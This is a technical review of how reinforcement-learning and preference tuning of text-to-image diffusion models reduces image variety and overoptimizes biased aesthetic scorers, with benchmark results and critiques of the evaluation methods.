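*Flow-GRPO* generates a group of 24 images per prompt. A composition that makes up 20% of the model's outputs for a prompt appears in more than 99% of groups, but one that makes up 1% appears in 21%, and one that makes up 0.1% appears in only 2.4%. Training therefore rarely reinforces such a rare composition, however high it would score. Lochab and colleagues conclude that an output is unlikely to recover once its probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of images generated per prompt.

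A KL penalty does not fully solve this, because training also estimates the penalty from the current model's images, as Liu and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. In the example with β = 0.1, the optimum gives composition 1 a share of 18%. If training has pushed that share down to 0.01%, composition 1 appears in about one group in 400. The penalty can still lower the probability of images that have become too common, but the samples contain almost no information about which missing images should replace them.

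Tan and colleagues describe how diversity losses accumulate over successive updates. Each update moves the generator toward a target made by multiplying the previous model's probabilities by e^A, where A is the advantage. The target therefore excludes anything the previous model had stopped producing.

The network may also be unable to represent the ideal optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then favours whichever reachable model earns slightly more reward, even if it is much less varied. Suppose training can reach only two models. One is varied, satisfies the prompt 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.1 from the base model. The other is repetitive, succeeds 99% of the time and has a divergence of 3. The repetitive model scores higher on the training objective whenever β is below 0.04/2.9, or about 0.014. The paper presents this as a qualitative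 prediction, and it would need testing on image generators.

### Why the early denoising steps matter

Because the early denoising steps settle the layout and subject, a generator can lose a composition long before there is a recognizable picture.

*DiverseGRPO* traced about 66% of the change in diversity to the first third of the denoising steps, by generating images with partly shared denoising paths and comparing the finished images with DreamSim. This figure is probably best treated as a rough guide. The paper's main text doesn't specify the generator, prompts or number of images, and a measure more sensitive to texture than DreamSim might give later steps more weight. The experiment also shows only where variety arises during generation, so it doesn't establish which steps lose it during tuning. Still, GRPO gives every step on a path the same advantage, so a high final score reinforces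 the early choice of layout along with the later polishing.

The KL penalty is also weakest in the early steps. For one step, it is

(shift in the centre of the bell curve)² / (2 × variance)

The noise variance is largest in the early steps. With *Flow-GRPO*'s noise setting, the penalty for the same change in the network's prediction is 81 times as large at t = 0.1, near the end of generation, as at t = 0.9. Liu and colleagues see this as a mismatch, since the penalty restricts fine detail far more than layout. The penalty correctly measures the change in probabilities, because a small shift is harder to detect in heavy noise, but it does not measure how different the finished images look. One proposed remedy therefore constrains the early steps separately.

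The randomness of the individual steps is also a poor guide to how varied the images are. In language models, researchers often track entropy, which measures how unpredictable each word choice is, and add a bonus to keep it high. Tan and colleagues show that this doesn't work for flow models. The program fixes the width of each step's bell curve in advance, and training moves only the centre. In the single-pixel example from the previous section, the standard deviation would be about 0.22 both before and after tuning. Tuning doesn't change the randomness of the starting noise either.

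In experiments, the entropy of the generation steps stayed constant while the images became more alike in the scorer's feature space. The tuned generator receives as much random noise as the base model, but it turns different noise into increasingly similar images. An entropy bonus on the individual steps can't raise their entropy, so it can't prevent this.

### What carries over to DPO

DPO has the same ideal optimum, with the reward implicit in people's choices. If people prefer image A to image B with probability P, the ideal tuned model multiplies the base model's ratio of A to B by

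(P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

Suppose the base model produces two styles equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. With β = 1, the optimal model produces the first style 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the first style to the second rises to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the first style makes up 98% of the output. A style that only a modest majority prefers can therefore become almost the only one the model produces. If raters are evenly split, the base proportions don't change.

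This calculation assumes that the data record how often people disagree. If each pair has only one recorded choice, the loss for that pair keeps falling however far the model widens the gap between the two images. Early stopping and the network's limited ability to fit every pair then have to keep the gap from growing indefinitely. Diffusion-DPO also replaces probabilities with denoising errors, so real training may not reach the ideal optimum.

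Training on fixed pairs lacks the feedback that sampling creates. A watercolour in the dataset contributes to the loss at the same rate even if the generator has almost stopped producing watercolours. If raters preferred it to its partner, training continues to favour it. The replicator equation therefore doesn't describe this kind of training. Online DPO restores the feedback because it builds new pairs from the current model's images.

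The early steps also matter in Diffusion-DPO, because their importance comes from how denoising works. Diffusion-DPO compares the model's errors on noised copies of the preferred and rejected images, including very noisy copies in which little more than the layout remains. If preferred images tend to share a layout, those comparisons can shift the generator toward it, even though training never generates an image.

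## What do aesthetic and preference scorers reward, and when is a score overoptimized?

Preference tuning makes high-scoring images more common, so a tuned generator takes on its scorer's visual biases, whether or not people share them. These biases differ between scorers, and some become obvious only after long training exaggerates them.

### Visual biases

The LAION aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt, gives its highest scores to a narrow range of art. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) applied it to about 330,000 images from two art datasets and found that realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists scored highest. The audit also found demographic biases.

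*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image, found that HPSv2 and PickScore have nearly opposite biases. HPSv2 favoured bright light, vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while PickScore favoured dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. The size of the difference depends on the inpainting model. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), the colour ratings for HPSv2 and PickScore were 81.3 and 70.6 with one model, but 71.0 and 69.8 with another. Training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant images unnaturally vivid, but it improved FLUX.1 Fill, whose images had been plain.

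Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece rather than by denoising. Training with HPS again led to striking colours and over-saturated images, while training with an object detector led to simpler scenes with the object in the centre. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) also reports severe over-saturation with HPSv2, but an unnaturally dark style with another scorer, UnifiedReward.

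DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained with DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores, also tends toward strong colour. On a conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe its images as "hyper-saturated" and polished. They were describing example images, not reporting a measurement. Developers had also probably already tuned FLUX.1-dev for visual appeal.

A scorer's biases can affect what an image contains as well as how it looks. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a scorer from a diffusion model and used it to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. By step 780, the tuned model was adding people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none, apparently because images with people scored higher. The images also drifted toward anime or illustration unless the prompt specified a realistic style. The evidence is a handful of examples, so it doesn't show how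 often this happened.

Some defects raise a score. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes work showing that too much randomness in the sampler leaves noise in the images, which a scorer may score as fine texture. Hong and colleagues tested whether scorers penalize obvious structural flaws, using 202 pairs of one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. The clean image got the higher HPS score in only 53% of pairs and the higher LAION aesthetic score in 42%. For ImageReward, the figure was 68%, counting ties as half. A generator can therefore produce distorted objects without losing much reward.

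### When the prompt asks for something unattractive

*Position* (2026), by Guo, Qian and colleagues, argues that tuning toward an average taste overrides what individual users ask for. The paper is about images that break visual conventions on purpose, for example with blur, clashing colours, chaotic composition or unhappy faces.

Guo and colleagues built the prompts from 300 captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they chose two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting or detail. A language model then rewrote the caption to ask for a result that rating guidelines would normally call bad. Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten version.

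The first test measured how often scorers gave the higher score to the image that better fit the altered prompt. Another run of the same language model supplied the correct answers, and its judgments agreed well with human raters' (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, had an accuracy of 0.381, which is worse than guessing, while HPS-v2.1 had 0.565 and PickScore 0.851. CLIP and BLIP, which match images to text and have no preference training, did better than all the preference scorers, at 0.913 and 0.965. In one pair, where the altered prompt specified poor lighting and noise, HPSv3 gave the conventional image 11.56 and the image that matched the prompt 0.17, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

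Several of the scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP or BLIP, so the prompts were probably not too complicated for them. However, the correct answer was usually the less conventional image. A model that gave less conventional images higher scores whatever the prompt would also do well, so the accuracies may overstate how well CLIP and BLIP match images to prompts.

Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test with faces. They generated happy faces, then edited each one to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. Each scorer rated both faces against a prompt describing the negative emotion, and was correct if it scored the matching face higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

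| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. Training a generator with such a scorer would reward images that contradict the prompt.

HPSv3 also gives low scores to real photographs and paintings. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and generated a clean image of the same content for each. Although the prompt asked for the photograph's style, the clean image scored 5.9 points higher on average. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would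 place them tenth of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators, though the comparison is loose because the generators' images came from different prompts. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their content was not hard to recognize.

HPSv3's data selection may explain part of this. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the training set includes only image pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the pairs on which tastes differ, so the scorer learns little about images that some people love and others dislike.

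### What tuned generators do with these requests

Guo and colleagues had each generator make one image from an original caption and a second from a prompt that asked for unconventional effects. They then used HPSv3 to score both images against the original caption. A small drop in score from the first image to the second suggests that the generator kept producing its usual attractive images. The score fell by 3.2 points for FLUX.1-dev but by only 1.1 for DanceFlux. For about 64% of the prompts, DanceFlux's second image showed the requested effects no better than its first.

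The other tuned models gave mixed results. The drop was 5.2 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.8 for the version tuned with PickScore, but a separate test showed no significant decline in how often the tuned version followed the request. Playground v2.5, a version of the generator SDXL tuned for aesthetics, fell about as much as SDXL, but its images started with higher scores and remained more conventional than SDXL's after the drop.

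FLUX.1 Krea provides a useful contrast with DanceFlux because its developers also used preference tuning. They started from a raw version of FLUX and tuned it toward their own team's taste, partly to avoid a typical AI look. Its score fell by 4.4 points, the most in the FLUX family. Guo and colleagues also gave the generators 30 neutral prompts with an emotion inserted and used BLIP to rate how clearly the face showed it:

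| Generator | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

DanceFlux became better at happy faces and much worse at faces showing other emotions. Krea matched it on happy faces and did far better on anger and sadness, though it was slightly worse than FLUX.1-dev on fear. HPSv3 still gave DanceFlux the higher score on all 20 pairs of images made from socially critical prompts, about subjects such as war and pollution.

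Preference tuning therefore doesn't always make a generator ignore unusual requests. Comparing Krea with DanceFlux can't show whether Krea's advantage comes from its narrower taste, rawer starting point or lighter tuning, because the two models may differ in all three. The comparison with FLUX.1-dev better isolates the effect of the extra training.

A polished default is a sensible product decision if most users want attractive pictures, and Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour general preferences by default. They object to overriding a user who has clearly asked for something else. A cheerful portrait is a reasonable response to the prompt "a portrait of a man", but it is an error if the prompt includes "angry". A generator can have an attractive default and still follow such requests. Nano Banana, Google's generator, produced conventionally attractive images from the original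 captions, and its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points when the prompts specified something else.

Another reply is that blur and noise are technical flaws. Guo and colleagues concede this might apply to clarity, but most of their other categories, such as emotion and brightness, are artistic choices. They also claim that users gradually adjust their taste to what the generators produce. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't study users.

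### The overoptimization curve

A biased scorer can still improve a generator, especially early in training. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking, also called overoptimization, as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. Asking people to judge every checkpoint is expensive, so researchers often use scorers held out from training instead.

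Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, plotted a held-out score against the trained score. Both usually rise at first. Overoptimization shows up where the held-out score levels off or falls while the trained score keeps rising. In the experiment that produced unrequested people and anime, the held-out score was PickScore, which rose with the trained score early on, then stalled or declined late in training.

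Overoptimization may not be detectable from the training score alone. In *Pref-GRPO*, the HPSv2 score kept rising even after the images became severely over-saturated around step 160.

Whether a model counts as overoptimized also depends on the choice of held-out measure. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with HPS, its images scored lower on containing the right objects and fitting the prompt, and PickScore showed no consistent rise. The LAION aesthetic score rose along with HPS, which could look like independent confirmation. On WISE, a separate benchmark, the HPS-trained model also beat the original on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

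If two scorers learned similar biases, both scores can rise while people like the images less. If the scorers have opposite biases, as HPSv2 and PickScore seemed to in the inpainting studies, one score can fall because the style has changed, even if quality hasn't. Several held-out scores are therefore better than one, and human judgments are still needed to check them.

### Explanations for overoptimization

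Zhang and colleagues proposed two causes of overoptimization in 2024. The first was that DDPO rewards only the finished image, although denoising produces it over many steps. They called this a failure to use the "inductive bias" of diffusion models, meaning their built-in step-by-step structure. Their method, TDPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate a reward for each intermediate image.

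The second proposed cause was primacy bias, the tendency of a reinforcement-learning system to overfit to its earliest experiences. Zhang and colleagues examined individual units in the critic and periodically reset some of them to new random values. Resetting inactive units made overoptimization worse, while resetting active ones reduced it. The researchers concluded that the active units carried the primacy bias and that the inactive ones helped prevent overfitting.

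In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, TDPO preserved held-out scores better than DDPO or AlignProp did, and resetting active units in TDPO's critic helped further. These results support the method more strongly than the general explanation that the critic's active units cause overoptimization, since DDPO and AlignProp overoptimize without such a critic. The results don't show which features the scorers wrongly reward.

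*Pref-GRPO* suggests a cause of overoptimization more specific to GRPO. As training proceeds, the images in a group get nearly equal scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which turns tiny differences into large advantages. Once the model has made the obvious improvements, the remaining differences may mostly reflect the scorer's quirks, such as higher scores for slightly stronger colour, and training would reinforce these as strongly as it did the earlier improvements.

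### A corrected score

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, tried to combine progress on a task and loss of image quality in one number. One of their tasks was to draw legible text. The reward r came from a text-recognition program, which checked whether it could read the requested words. They also used UnifiedReward to rate prompt match, coherence and style from 1 to 5, and averaged the three ratings to get û. The corrected score is

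r·(û − 3) + 0.2

They subtract 3 because û usually falls between 3 and 4, and add 0.2 only to make the graphs easier to draw. For FLUX.1-dev before and during *Flow-GRPO* training, the results were:

| Model | Text reward r | Average rating û | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 3.426 | 0.449 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.400 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.295 | 0.481 |

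Between steps 160 and 400, the reward rose but the corrected score fell. In the images, the generator had made the lettering huge, which helped the recognition program but crowded out everything else, in one case turning a map into a giant banner.

Wang and colleagues also asked 21 people to compare images from the original model, the two *Flow-GRPO* checkpoints and their own method, GDRO. On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were for a tie among the three tuned versions, so the rise in reward from 0.87 to 0.95 made almost no visible difference. On overall quality, the original model received 33% of the votes, the step-160 checkpoint 18% and the step-400 checkpoint 8%.

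These votes show a weakness in the corrected score. People chose the step-160 checkpoint for quality only about half as often as the original model, but its corrected score was higher because, in the formula, the improvement in text outweighed the loss of quality. The score's decline from step 160 to step 400 also depends on the constant 3. If the formula subtracted 2 instead, step 400 would score 1.435 and step 160 would score 1.420. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score tracks the trend of reward hacking without measuring it precisely. Their experiments also used rewards for legible text and correct objects, so they don't show when training on a preference scorer becomes harmful.

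### Good images that are all alike

Researchers often treat a loss of variety as a form of overoptimization. *PAST* (2026), for example, defines reward hacking as high-scoring outputs that lack "diversity or authenticity". The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. Here are two training runs with invented numbers:

| | Trained score | Held-out quality score | Average pairwise distance |
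|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Run A | 24 | 55 | 0.20 |
| Run B | 24 | 42 | 0.60 |

Suppose tuning run A improves each image but makes the images for each prompt much more alike. In run B, the generator learns to exploit the scorer, perhaps by adding false texture, but its compositions stay as varied as they were. Held-out quality scores would detect only the problem in run B, because they rate one image at a time.

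Overoptimization requires the scorer to be wrong about something, but a generator can lose variety even when the scorer is accurate. Even if a scorer predicted average human preference perfectly, training with a small KL penalty would still concentrate the output on the highest-scoring images. A better scorer can therefore prevent distorted hands and excessive saturation without stopping the generator from repeating one excellent composition.

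In the *Flow-GRPO* run without a KL penalty, as in run A, scores rose while the images settled into a single style. Zhang and colleagues compared models tuned by different methods to the same aesthetic score, about 7. The images from DDPO and AlignProp had similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight, while those from TDPO were more varied. They took this as evidence that TDPO reduces overoptimization, but it is more direct evidence that models with equal scores can differ in variety. They used the same seed throughout, so the comparison is across prompts and doesn't measure default variety.

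Preference tuning can reduce diversity without obvious reward hacking. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which introduced SRPO, reports no such hacking with three different scorers. But in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, SRPO reduced the variety of photographic tones in FLUX.1-dev's images, which a check on the quality of individual images could easily miss.

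## How much variety do tuned image models lose?

Chen and colleagues ran the DivGenBench benchmark on FLUX.1-dev before and after tuning, and SRPO's effect on photographic tone was one of the milder results. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO reduced variety more. With HPS-v2.1 as the only scorer in training, both methods lost variety on all four of the benchmark's scores, and Flow-GRPO's score for the range of art styles dropped by three-quarters.

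### What DivGenBench measures

The benchmark has 800 prompts for each of four properties: identity, style, layout and tone. Chen and colleagues made them by filling templates with keywords. The identity prompts describe people by age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. The style prompts pair one of 27 art styles with an unrelated subject, such as a fire hydrant in the Rococo style. The layout prompts specify two to five objects of one kind, such as three boats on a white background. The tone prompts add one of 18 keywords for saturation, contrast or brightness.

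The face-recognition network ArcFace turns each generated face into an embedding. The identity score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these embeddings, so lower values mean more varied faces. Higher is better on the other three scores.

Style coverage compares generated images with real paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection. A program matches each generated image to the WikiArt painting with the most similar style, then counts the different paintings matched. It estimates how many would be matched with unlimited images, and divides that by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. Suppose 100 generated images match only 20 different paintings, while 100 real ones match 60. With so few different paintings to match, 100 generated images would almost certainly have matched them all, so the first estimate stays at 20. The second rises to about 88 because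 many paintings haven't been matched yet. Style coverage is then 20/88, or 0.23.

The tone score is simpler. The program computes each image's average saturation, average brightness and contrast, then adds up the standard deviations of these three values across all the images. If half the images had a brightness of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, brightness would add 0.2 to the score.

These three scores measure requested variety, because the prompts ask for different faces, styles and tones. They do not measure whether each image matches its own prompt. A generator that produced Rococo images for Cubist prompts and Cubist images for Rococo prompts would get the same style coverage as one that got both right.

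The layout score instead compares several images made from the same prompt. The prompt fixes how many boats there should be but not where they go, so the score measures default variety. An object detector draws a box around each boat, and the program pairs up the boxes in two images and averages their overlap. The score is 1 minus this average, so it is 0 if three boats sit in exactly the same places in both images. Counting mistakes also raise the score. If one image has a fourth boat, the average overlap falls to 3/4 and the score rises to 0.25, even though the other three boats haven't moved.

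### FLUX.1-dev before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues tuned the model twice with each method, once with HPS-v2.1 as the only scorer and once with the CLIP score added. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps, and SRPO ran for the 20 steps its developers recommend.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 score | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Tonal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
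| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS only | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS only | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO, HPS only | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

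When trained with HPS alone, Flow-GRPO lost 75% of the base model's style coverage, 59% of its tonal variance and 31% of its layout dispersion, and its faces became 40% more similar. DanceGRPO raised the HPS score almost as much but lost much less diversity, with drops of 27% for style, 37% for tone and 13% for layout. The size of the gain in score therefore doesn't determine the size of the loss. The diversity measures have different scales, so a 75% drop in style coverage isn't necessarily worse than a 59% drop in tonal variance.

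Flow-GRPO might also have kept more variety with settings tuned for HPS-v2.1. Chen and colleagues instead used settings from a stable run with PickScore, a different scorer.

Counting errors raise the layout score, so they can't explain the lower scores. Flow-GRPO's accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. In the examples Chen and colleagues show, both GRPO methods often draw the wrong number of objects. The true loss of layout variety could therefore be larger than 31%.

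Human judgments matched the automatic scores on the direction of the change. Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators sets of images from five models and asked which model best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetition. For tone, the untuned FLUX.1-dev received 26.7% of the votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, FLUX.1-dev received 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. The votes rank the models but don't measure how large the differences looked.

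Adding CLIP as a second scorer seems to help Flow-GRPO, which kept about three times as much style coverage as with HPS alone and produced faces no more alike than the base model's. But its HPS score also rose by only 0.033 instead of 0.057, so some of the improvement may come from optimizing less strongly for HPS. With CLIP added, DanceGRPO's faces became more varied than the base model's, but its style coverage fell further than it had without CLIP. Even its CLIP score was slightly lower with CLIP as a training scorer (0.286) than without it (0.293). The results have no margins of error, so it's hard to know how seriously to take differences of this size.

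SRPO did better than the base model on identity, style and layout when it was trained on HPS alone. But its HPS score ended at 0.296, below the 0.310 that FLUX.1-dev had before tuning. Training that doesn't raise the score would be expected to cause little loss of variety, so SRPO's results don't show that training can raise the HPS score without reducing variety.

### Running the same prompt many times

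In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues measured default variety directly. They tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and made 40 images for each of 40 prompts, using the same seeds for every model. These are the results for training with PickScore, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Model | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi Score | PickScore (rescaled) |
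|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.748 | 0.268 | 1.00 | 79.0 | 0.27 |
| DDPO | 0.397 | 0.106 | 0.22 | 39.2 | 0.59 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.111 | 0.20 | 36.9 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.110 | 0.29 | 43.7 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.00 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.07 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.08 | 39.1 | 0.74 |

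After training with PickScore, the average DreamSim distance between images from the same prompt fell by 49% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 42% for the newer model under GRPO without the KL penalty. With HPSv2 instead, it fell by 43% and 40%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the PickScore comparison with 100 prompts for the older model and 200 for the newer one, it fell by 45% and 44%. In the example images, the tuned models repeated the same animal breeds, poses and backgrounds.

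The measured loss depends on the choice of distance. With PickScore, CLIP distances shrank more than DreamSim distances, by 59% and 54%. With HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CLIP distances shrank by only 33%, less than DreamSim distances did. As a rough average over scorers and measures, tuning halved default variety in these experiments.

Recall, which is harder to interpret, is the share of the base model's images that have close counterparts among the tuned model's images, so the base model scores 1 by definition. A model whose whole look has changed would score low however varied its images were, so a recall of 0.07 may overstate the loss of variety. One method in the comparison leaves the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium unchanged and only adds noise to the prompt embedding during generation. It increased the DreamSim distance to 0.687, but its recall was 0.70. Some of the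 drop in recall after tuning must similarly reflect a change of style.

A set of 40 images can't have a Vendi Score above 40, so the scores of 73 and 79 must come from images pooled across prompts. These scores therefore combine variety among images of the same subject with variety between subjects, and the fall to 36 could reflect a loss of either or both.

These figures describe the end of training, but variety declines gradually. Liu and colleagues plotted GRPO's images in DreamSim's feature space at successive stages of training, and the area the images cover shrinks continually. *DiverseGRPO* shows the same decline for Flow-GRPO. Stopping early would therefore preserve some variety, but the reward would be lower.

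The KL penalty recovered surprisingly little of the lost DreamSim distance, about a tenth in both generators, whereas the *Flow-GRPO* experiment had produced varied images with a KL penalty and an almost unchanged PickScore. The two results may be compatible. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.001, which may have been too weak to matter, and the *Flow-GRPO* evidence was a set of example images, in which a modest loss would be hard to see. The penalty reduced reward very little. In three of the four combinations of generator and scorer, the run with the penalty ended with a reward at least as high as the run without it.

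### A method with more reward and more variety

Higher reward did not come with lower variety in experiments on LOOP, the method that compares each image with the average of the others made from its prompt. Gupta and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2 for aesthetics and compared LOOP with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DDPO builds on. Their four prompts each named a different animal (hippopotamus, octopus, snail and cheetah). They measured variety as the average CLIP distance between images in a batch.

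For every animal, PPO had the lowest variety and LOOP with four images per prompt had the highest reward. Using more images per prompt increased both reward and variety. On a separate test set, LOOP had an average aesthetic score of 7.71, compared with 6.68 for PPO.

Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the comparison within each group, which rewards any image that scores higher than the others and so can make several kinds of image more likely at once. A simpler explanation is that when the model makes four images for a prompt instead of one, less common compositions have more chances to be rewarded before the model stops producing them.

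Comparing images within a group is unlikely to protect variety on its own. GRPO also does this, but in the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, it used groups of eight and lost slightly more DreamSim distance than DDPO at nearly the same reward. The two studies may disagree because LOOP, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, or because they used different scorers or generators.

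The LOOP comparison covers only four prompts and omits the base model, so it ranks the tuned methods but can't show how much variety either lost. CLIP distance may also miss repeated poses and layouts. Still, the comparison is a useful counterexample to the idea that every gain in reward reduces variety by a fixed amount.

### What else could lower the scores

Some variety isn't worth keeping. If a base model sometimes produces mangled images, these will be far from everything else, and removing them will lower the average distance. Suppose two out of ten images are broken, the eight good ones are all 0.5 apart, and every pair that includes a broken image is 0.8 apart. The average over all 45 pairs is 0.61. If tuning replaces the two broken images with good ones, the average falls to 0.50, a drop of 18%, although the user has lost no useful variety.

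The disappearance of broken images could explain part of the 42% fall for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but probably not most of it. To explain the whole fall in the average distance between images, from 0.647 to 0.376, about 25% of the base model's images would have to be broken and at a distance of 1.0 from every other image. Even at a distance of 1.5, 13% would have to be broken. A defect like an extra finger wouldn't move an image that far. A cleaner test would discard the bad images from both models before measuring the distances, or ask people to count the acceptable options in each set.

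Images that ignore the prompt inflate variety in the same way. If someone asks for a red car and the base model sometimes draws a blue one, a model that always gets the colour right will produce less varied but better images. Improved prompt-following can't explain the loss of variety in a model trained with Flow-GRPO on HPS alone, however. On DivGenBench, its images became more alike while its CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.283 and its GenEval accuracy also fell, so it was following prompts less well.

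Even before any of the reinforcement learning, FLUX.1-dev's style coverage was only 0.179, so by this measure its images covered about 18% as much of WikiArt's range as real paintings did. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, which pair broad styles with subjects such as fire hydrants. Some of it probably comes from earlier training. The percentages for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO leave out any loss from that training, so they probably understate the total loss in a finished product.

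Guidance and distillation can also reduce the variety of a model's images, so a fair test of preference tuning has to use the same guidance setting and number of denoising steps for the base and tuned models. Researchers could also raise the base model's guidance until its images score as well as the tuned model's, if that is possible, and then compare how much variety each has left.

### Comparing methods at the same quality

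Variety falls as training proceeds, so any method can appear to preserve it if training stops early enough. SRPO kept its variety on DivGenBench but failed to raise the HPS score, so comparing it with Flow-GRPO confuses the effect of the method with how much progress each model made. One solution is to save checkpoints throughout training and plot variety against reward for each method. A method whose curve lies above another's keeps more variety at the same reward.

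*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu et al.) compares pairs of checkpoints with nearly equal reward or nearly equal variety. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu et al.) also compares models of similar quality. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its method had 19% more DreamSim variety than Flow-GRPO at almost the same PickScore, so the loss of variety depends on the training method as well as the score.

That comparison also has weaknesses. The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, because the penalty slowed improvement so much that the two methods would not have reached comparable quality. Flow-GRPO's developers had used the penalty to preserve variety, so the new method was compared with a version that lacked its main safeguard. The results table also leaves out the untuned model. Three of the table's four diversity measures, including FID, measure how far the images have moved from the base model's, which can happen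 without any loss of variety.

Models with the same score on the trained reward can still differ in quality. On DivGenBench, training with Flow-GRPO on HPS alone raised the HPS score by 18%, but PickScore stayed at about 0.24, ImageReward rose slightly, and a separate aesthetic score fell from 6.42 to 5.89. By most of these held-out measures, the model lost a lot of variety for little or no improvement in quality. An earlier checkpoint might have produced equally good images with more variety.

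None of these experiments includes Diffusion-DPO. Gupta and colleagues left it out because, unlike their method, it doesn't query a scorer during training. The losses measured under reinforcement learning may not apply to it, especially because DPO gets no feedback on the model's own samples. Anyone comparing a DPO model's variety before and after training would also need to check how much the model had improved. The one that Xue and colleagues trained, for example, hardly gained on HPS-v2.1. If it turned out to be as varied as its base model, the most likely reason would be that training had barely changed it.

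### Who runs the comparisons

All four of these papers introduce a new method, and three of them present it as a fix for lost variety. Chen and colleagues, for instance, report that their method beats even the untuned FLUX.1-dev on all four DivGenBench scores. Researchers who introduce a method have an incentive to work harder on it than on the older methods they compare it with, and they also choose the older methods' settings.

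In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, the new method reached a rescaled PickScore of 0.92 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 0.59 for GRPO, even though GRPO trained only on PickScore and the new method also had to pursue diversity. Liu and colleagues argue that keeping more variety helps a model find better images. This is plausible, because a model that has stopped producing a composition can't learn that it would score well. But such a large gap could also mean that GRPO had poor settings or too little training.

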